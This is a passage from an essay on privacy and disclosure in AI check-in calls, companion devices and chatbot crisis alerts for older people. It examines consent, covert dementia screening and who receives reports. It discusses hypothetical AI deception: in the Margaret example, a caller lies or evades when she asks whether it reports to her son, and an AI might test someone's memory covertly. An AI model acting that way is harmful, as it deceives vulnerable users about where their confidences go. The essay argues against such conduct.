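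How the system asks affects what it learns. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that do healthcare work, includes a simulated patient called Leila Khalil, a 76-year-old retired teacher with post-traumatic stress disorder. The agent must phone her and get her to agree to join a care programme. She agrees during the call only if the agent meets five conditions. For example, it must check that she is somewhere private and that the time suits her, and ask permission before mentioning trauma, her depression scores or her family. If it pushes a questionnaire too early, she goes quiet and refuses.

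Khalil is a scripted character, but many real people would react as she does. Even an agent that politely gets her permission for every subject it raises could still pass her answers to someone she has never heard of.

People may also confide in a machine because it is a machine. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an on-screen interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of disclosing things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was controlling it, presumably because they thought nobody was judging them. If an older woman opens up to a caller because she knows it is an AI, and an official reads a summary of the call that afternoon, she has confided in it under the mistaken belief that no person would find out what she said.

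### Check-in calls and the officials who read the reports

CareCall, the South Korean service that phoned Chung Yun-hee when she was ill, sends a report to the local government official in charge after each call, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sejong Telecom Signs Business Agreement with Naver Cloud*. It also remembers past conversations so that it can ask about them next time. Asia Business Daily's *Naver 'Clova Care Call' Expands to Metropolitan Area Local Governments* describes a 2022 pilot with 300 households in Seoul, in which officials monitored the conversations for signs of a crisis.

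*Who is left behind?* describes how researchers in the Jeongeup pilot also collected transcripts of the calls. People agree to use these services, but a woman who has heard only that "a computer will ring to see how you are" may not guess that the council will be told if she says she doesn't want to wake up tomorrow. She should know this, even though she might be glad of it.

The newest evidence that the calls help is weaker than it looks. Naver (2026) published an evaluation by researchers at Yonsei University, who put the service's social value at about 14.4 billion won for the institutions that answered their survey. They attributed around three-quarters of this to preventing suicides and solitary deaths, in which someone dies alone and nobody finds the body for some time. To calculate that share, they multiplied the number of times the calls had detected a risk of such a death by the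 cost to society of one death. This treats every detected risk as a death prevented, although most people at risk of suicide do not die by it.

According to the summary, CareCall also cut solitary deaths among people aged 60 and over by 44.2%. But the body of the evaluation reports only that the death rate rose less in provinces with the service than in provinces without it. That comparison covers just two provinces of each kind and includes deaths at all ages.

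Emergency visits by people aged 60 and over fell by 9.2% compared with similar districts. Most people in that age group never received a call from CareCall, so something else probably explains much of the fall. The researchers credit the calls with keeping only about 48 people a year out of emergency departments. They surveyed the institutions that use CareCall and recommend also surveying the people who receive the calls.

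A smaller study did measure the older people's wellbeing. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (2025) gave 100 people in Pyeongchang county a smart speaker that asked them questions every day, along with occasional AI telephone calls. After six months, their average depression score had fallen from 5.7 to 4.0 on a 27-point scale, and their anxiety and quality of life had improved slightly. The study had no comparison group, so the speaker may not have caused these changes. The main outcome, the burden on their carers, did not change significantly, but carers felt less strongly that they were the only person their relative could depend on.

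The speaker also connected people to a control centre if they said "Help me". This happened three times, each time because the speaker had wrongly detected the phrase. If someone stopped answering the daily questions, the system by default waited three days before flagging the case for staff, who reviewed cases on working days. A woman who fell on Thursday evening and couldn't call out might lie there until Monday.

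Older people in Pyeongchang could also refuse to take part, and 250 of the 556 whom the researchers first identified did. Khor and Choi (2026), in *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, likewise found that CareCall users engaged with the calls in very different ways, and concluded that no one service suits everybody. A randomised trial, registered with ISRCTN as *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults*, should show the benefits more clearly by comparing usual care alone with usual care plus two AI calls a week for 12 weeks.

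### Companions that pass things on

Bang Chun-ja, 78, lives alone in Yongin, south of Seoul. Her local government gave her a doll called Hyodol, which greets her when she comes home, reminds her to take her medicine and tells her it loves her, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). She has been through a difficult divorce and severe depression, and said that with the doll "I never get hurt". About 14,500 of the dolls are in use in South Korea.

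The doll also records information about sleep, mood, meals and pain. Kim Ji-hee, who runs the company, says that users agree in advance to share these recordings with their welfare workers, and that the company uses voice recordings only internally, to train the doll's chatbot. By Kim's account, nobody is monitoring Bang secretly.

Kim designed the doll to seem like a grandchild who depends on its owner, and one of its greetings is "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day". A real grandchild who asked the owner about her back pain wouldn't normally send the answer to the council. Danaher worried about robots that hide what they can do. This company discloses the reporting at the start, but each affectionate exchange afterwards makes the reporting easier to forget.

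The doll could remind her without breaking character. If she says her back hurts, it could ask, "Shall I tell your welfare worker?" She would then know where the information was going, and could say no on a day when she only wanted to complain.

In the United States, a lamp-like device called ElliQ offers similar companionship and safety monitoring. In 2025, its maker began offering relatives updates through an app, with the older person's permission. In some ways, sharing what a father says with his daughter is more sensitive than sharing it with a welfare worker, because she is often the person he is complaining about.

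Companionship could justify using a companion device even if its reports were useless, but the evidence that these devices provide good company is also thin. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials that measured loneliness in 190 people and finds no significant reduction. The confidence interval runs from an enormous improvement to a large deterioration, so the trials don't show whether these agents help. Bang's account is better evidence of what the doll does for her than an average from such small trials.

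### Chatbots that alert someone

General chatbots were not built to monitor anyone's health, but more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened.

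The next month OpenAI introduced parental controls. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent may get an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. The company also said it would contact the authorities if an under-18 user was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents. In August it had said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

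Adults have had their own version since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works.

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to begin the conversation.
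3. Trained staff review the case, with the aim of finishing within an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a brief message that self-harm has come up in a worrying way, with advice on how to talk about it. The message contains no transcript.

This avoids the worst mistakes of Samaritans Radar, because the person at risk chooses who can be alerted and is warned before an alert might go out. The warning also lets her correct the software if, for instance, she was writing a short story. She can remove the contact if she changes her mind.

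Because the feature is voluntary, people in the greatest danger may never turn it on. NPR reports that setting it up may be hard for someone in crisis. Anyone who enrols on the night they need help also has to wait for their contact to accept. People would do better to enrol while they are well, much as some people with bipolar disorder make advance agreements.

Some users may say less once they know an alert is possible. If so, the alerts would miss the people who most wanted to hide their thoughts, and those people would lose a place to talk. But secretly alerting relatives would only delay this until users found out, and a service with so many users couldn't keep the alerts secret for long.

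A daughter could use her father's phone to name herself as his contact. He would still see the warning before any alert, so he would have a good chance of finding out what she had done. If a care company copies only one part of the design, it should probably be the warning.

### Diagnosis that nobody asked for

Conversation also contains clues to dementia. People in the early stages may pause more, use vaguer words or repeat a story. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a test in which GPT-4 sorted transcripts by whether the speaker had mild cognitive impairment. On 52 cases that the developers had held back, it correctly identified 77% of those with impairment and 83% of those without. In 2019, researchers from Apple, the drug company Eli Lilly and the health data company Evidation reported that people with mild impairment or early Alzheimer's disease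 typed more slowly on their phones than healthy people. Gait sensors can pick up related changes.

The participants in such studies agree to take part. Covert diagnosis means running the same software on someone who thinks he is only chatting, typing or walking to the kitchen. An AI caller that remembers earlier conversations could test a man's memory every day by asking what they talked about the day before, and he would take the question for friendliness.

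*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% to 15% of people over 65 have mild cognitive impairment. Even if the rate were 15%, a check-in service that screened 1,000 older people with GPT-4's accuracy in that test would correctly flag about 116 people and wrongly flag about 145. More than half of the people flagged wouldn't have the impairment, and nobody could tell them so because they wouldn't know about the test. Newer models may well be more accurate.

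A defender can say that dementia often goes undiagnosed and that this harms people. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening*, cite a finding that 93% of dementia cases in China went undetected. They also point out that lecanemab, a drug that slows decline, has worked only in the early stages. An early diagnosis also gives people time to plan, including for monitoring.

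These are good arguments for screening, but the person can't benefit from it while the result is kept from him. A man can't start taking lecanemab, or write down what he wants done about cameras, without learning that something may be wrong with him. Until someone tells him, only other people can act on the result. His children might take over his bank account, a care company might raise its price, or his doctor might start to doubt what he says about his hip.

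Some people would also prefer not to know. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, choose not to take the genetic test. Alzheimer's disease is more treatable than it was, so the choice is different, but a man of 85 could still reasonably decide not to spend his remaining years watching for symptoms.

Hu and colleagues interviewed 24 people in China at risk of cognitive disorders, seven family carers and five clinicians about AI screening that people would take knowingly. Participants liked the idea of screening at home or in the community, where it might be less stressful. The people at risk and the carers wanted a result straight away, while the clinicians thought the AI should only recommend seeing a doctor. This disagreement about how to deliver the news is possible only when people know they are being screened.

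A system may also notice something worrying without screening for it, as a hairdresser may notice an odd mole. If a man tells an AI caller the same story four times in one conversation, the caller can tell him gently that he has mentioned it before, and ask whether he has been having trouble with his memory and would like to see a doctor. It would be much worse to say nothing to him and put "possible dementia" in his daughter's weekly summary.

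### Whom the system works for

The customer for these systems is often someone other than the person who talks to them. Black Enterprise's *'Checkwell Call' Is A Black-Owned Business That Uses AI To Address Challenges* (2026) describes an American service that offers wellness calls for older people and peace of mind for their families. A South Korean company launched daily AI calls to elderly parents in August 2026 to ease the burden on children in their fifties and sixties, according to ZDNet Korea.

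A company can fairly sell a worried son peace of mind. But if it depends on his subscription, it has reasons to give him more detail than his mother would like and to keep her talking. If she asks the AI to stop calling her, the company loses him as a customer, even if he is happy with the service.

American lawyers face a similar conflict when someone else pays a client's bill. They may accept the payment only if the client gives informed consent, the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgement and the client's secrets stay protected. An AI caller could meet the first two conditions but usually not the third, because the son is paying for a report on what his mother says. The company should therefore not present the caller to her as someone she can confide in.

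Her interests may conflict with his. She may tell the AI that he has been borrowing money from her, or that she has met a man at the lunch club. If a care home pays for the system, her complaints about the food or a rough carer may go to the manager who hired the carer. Someone in her position needs at least one thing she can talk to that doesn't report to the people she depends on, or a reliable way to keep some subjects out of the report.

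Older people seem slightly more comfortable with a system that uses what they say than with one that passes it on. Viranda and colleagues had 80 older adults talk to a voice assistant for three days and rate their comfort with different uses of their data from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.50 for the assistant using the data to personalise its help, 5.28 for sharing it with clinicians and 5.05 for sharing it with relatives and other care partners. Participants were least comfortable with the use of their reminiscences, which a friendly companion is good at getting people to share.

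These differences are small, and the researchers asked about sharing on the second day and about the assistant's own use of the data on the third, when people may have got used to the assistant. The participants were also fairly familiar with technology. Still, the ratings varied enough by recipient and type of data for Viranda and colleagues to recommend separate permissions that people can change. For example, someone could let the assistant use her sleep data to help her but keep that data out of the summary for her family.

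The same device can also serve both the person being monitored and the family monitoring her, and the two uses can be hard to separate. *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* (Salai, Kirton and colleagues, 2022) quotes a British care professional who described a woman with an Alexa device that had a screen. She had told her family that she had taken her tablets when she hadn't, so they now "drop in" by video and watch her take them. The professional thought this was better than daily phone calls, and it may well be better for her health. But people also use these devices to listen to music, and a woman who thinks of hers as a music player may forget that her family can watch her through it.

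### What AI developers tell their models to do

Many care products run on models from a few large developers, some of which publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in its current style in January 2026. OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, included the points below by the end of 2025. Both companies revise these documents from time to time.

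| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind, and should generally avoid deliberate vagueness | The model should not mislead the user by false statements or by withholding facts that would change her understanding |
| Instructions from the company running the product | It may limit what Claude discusses, but may not turn Claude against the user | It may not make the model lie to the user, though she may ask for this herself |
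| Wellbeing | Claude should consider the user's long-term wellbeing and help her find support from other people too | The model should not encourage isolation or emotional dependence |
| Paternalism | If a legal choice endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour her autonomy | The model should not steer the user towards an agenda of its own |

Under both sets of rules, a son or a care company can tell the model to keep to certain topics, but can't tell it to deceive the mother about the reports. The Model Spec's exception for the user's own request also fits the father who asked in advance that nobody keep reminding him about a sensor, at least while the model can be sure the request was his.

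Under both documents, a model has more freedom to withhold information than to lie. In both, the default is to volunteer relevant information, but other considerations, such as a company's legitimate business reasons, can outweigh it. A care company could argue that repeated reminders about the reports would upset its users. That argument is weak when a user is about to confide something because she thinks it will stay private, since knowing about the reports would change her mind.

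The rules also can't make a model tell the truth about something it doesn't know. In the system that Viranda and colleagues tested, one model talked to the participant and a separate model wrote a summary afterwards. If a care product works the same way and sends the summary to the son, the model on the phone may tell his mother, sincerely but wrongly, that it reports nothing. The product's developer has to tell that model what happens to the conversation.

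The company also cannot assume that the model will always give a notice it has been told to give. Viranda and colleagues found that their assistant sounded coherent but left out many required components, delivering only about 54% of them in sessions on physical wellness. The assistant used a 2024 model, and newer ones follow instructions better. Playing a recorded sentence about the reports at the start of every call would still be safer than relying on the model to mention them.

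### "Do you tell my son what I say?"

In an invented example, Margaret is 81 and her memory is failing. Her son Peter pays for an AI to call her every evening, and each morning he gets a short summary of how she slept, what she ate and how she seemed. Peter told her about the summaries when he signed up, but she has forgotten. One evening she tells the AI she has been crying about her husband, then stops and asks, "Do you tell my son what I say?"

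The caller could lie and say, "No, this is just between us," and she would probably relax. But she is asking so that she can decide, within seconds, what to say next, so the lie matters even though she may not remember it tomorrow. It is worse than soothing a woman by telling her that her dead mother is on her way, because it gets her to reveal things she might have kept to herself. If Peter then rings and asks why she was crying, she will know something is wrong even if she can't remember what the caller told her.

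The caller could evade the question by saying, "Peter cares about you very much. Tell me about your husband." A carer trained to distract people from upsetting subjects might say something similar. Margaret would reasonably take this as a no, even if every word were true. If she noticed the evasion, she might wonder what the caller was hiding.

It could also give a truthful answer that is no use to her. If it explained data processing, retention periods and Peter's account settings, she would stop following by the second sentence.

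A better answer is, "Yes. I send Peter a short note every morning about how you are. Is there anything you'd like me to leave out?" This answers her question directly, names the person she is worried about and gives her a choice she can make now. If she says, "Don't tell him I was crying," and the product allows it, the caller can agree to leave that out, adding that it would tell Peter if she were hurt or in danger. If the product doesn't allow it, the caller has to tell her so, even though it is too late to keep the crying out of the summary. She can then at least keep the rest to herself and ring a friend.

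She may ask again ten minutes later, and the caller should give the same short answer in the same tone. An AI system has an advantage over a tired relative here because it won't sound impatient. If the answer frightens her every time, somebody should change the arrangement, perhaps by ending the summaries and having Peter ring her himself.

She may also not think to ask, so the caller could begin each time with, "Hello Margaret, it's the computer that rings for Peter. I'll let him know how you're getting on." A card beside the phone could carry the same message.

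A voice that imitates Peter would make this much harder. Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea* describes an app that answers calls from people with dementia in imitations of their relatives' voices, to comfort them and relieve their carers. Salai and colleagues tried a milder approach, using a personalised human voice for reminders in the home of a woman with advanced dementia. A familiar voice may well be easier to follow. But if Margaret thinks she is talking to Peter, she can't ask whether the machine reports to him, and she might tell it something she would tell only her son.

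### Designs that share less

Many of these conflicts would be milder if relatives got less detail. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using blurred or abstract views where nobody needs a clear picture, storing summaries instead of raw data, and displaying visible signs of what a system senses and who can see it.

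In *A Glimpse, Not a Gaze*, Li, Katsuragawa and Wallace (2026) plan to test AI-generated sketches as an alternative to video. An older person and an adult child who live apart will each answer short surveys several times a day for ten days about what they are doing, their mood and whether they are free. Each will then see a simple drawing that matches the answers and say whether they would share it with the other. In interviews afterwards, they will sort the drawings into groups such as "Happy to Share" and "Never Share". There are no results yet.

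The drawings in this study are based on what people report about themselves, so no camera is involved. Children and parents also answer the same questions about each other, which few monitoring products ask them to do. A son who had to decide whether his mother could see a drawing of him on the sofa at eleven in the morning might become more careful about what he wanted to see of her.

If a product instead made its sketches from camera footage, the son would see only a figure in an armchair, but the camera would still have filmed his mother, and the company might still have the footage. Processing the images on the device and deleting them immediately would reduce that risk. She would need to know about the camera as well as the sketches, because she may object to being filmed.

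Less detail can also mislead. Software that has to choose from a few stock drawings might show a woman resting when she is lying on the floor. Her son may ring to check because a sketch looks less like evidence than a photograph does, but he could also find the sketch reassuring and not ring.

Sharing less reduces some of the harm of not telling. If Peter only receives a daily message that his mother has answered the phone, he learns nothing about her grief or her friend from the lunch club, and she has much less to lose if nobody reminds her about the message. Many people would probably behave the same way if they knew about such a message, so Benn's argument would have less force against it.

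But cutting the report down also makes it easier to tell Margaret about it. She can understand "Peter gets a message to say you've answered," and she is much less likely to object to that than to a transcript. If she would accept the report, the family loses its best excuse for not telling her.
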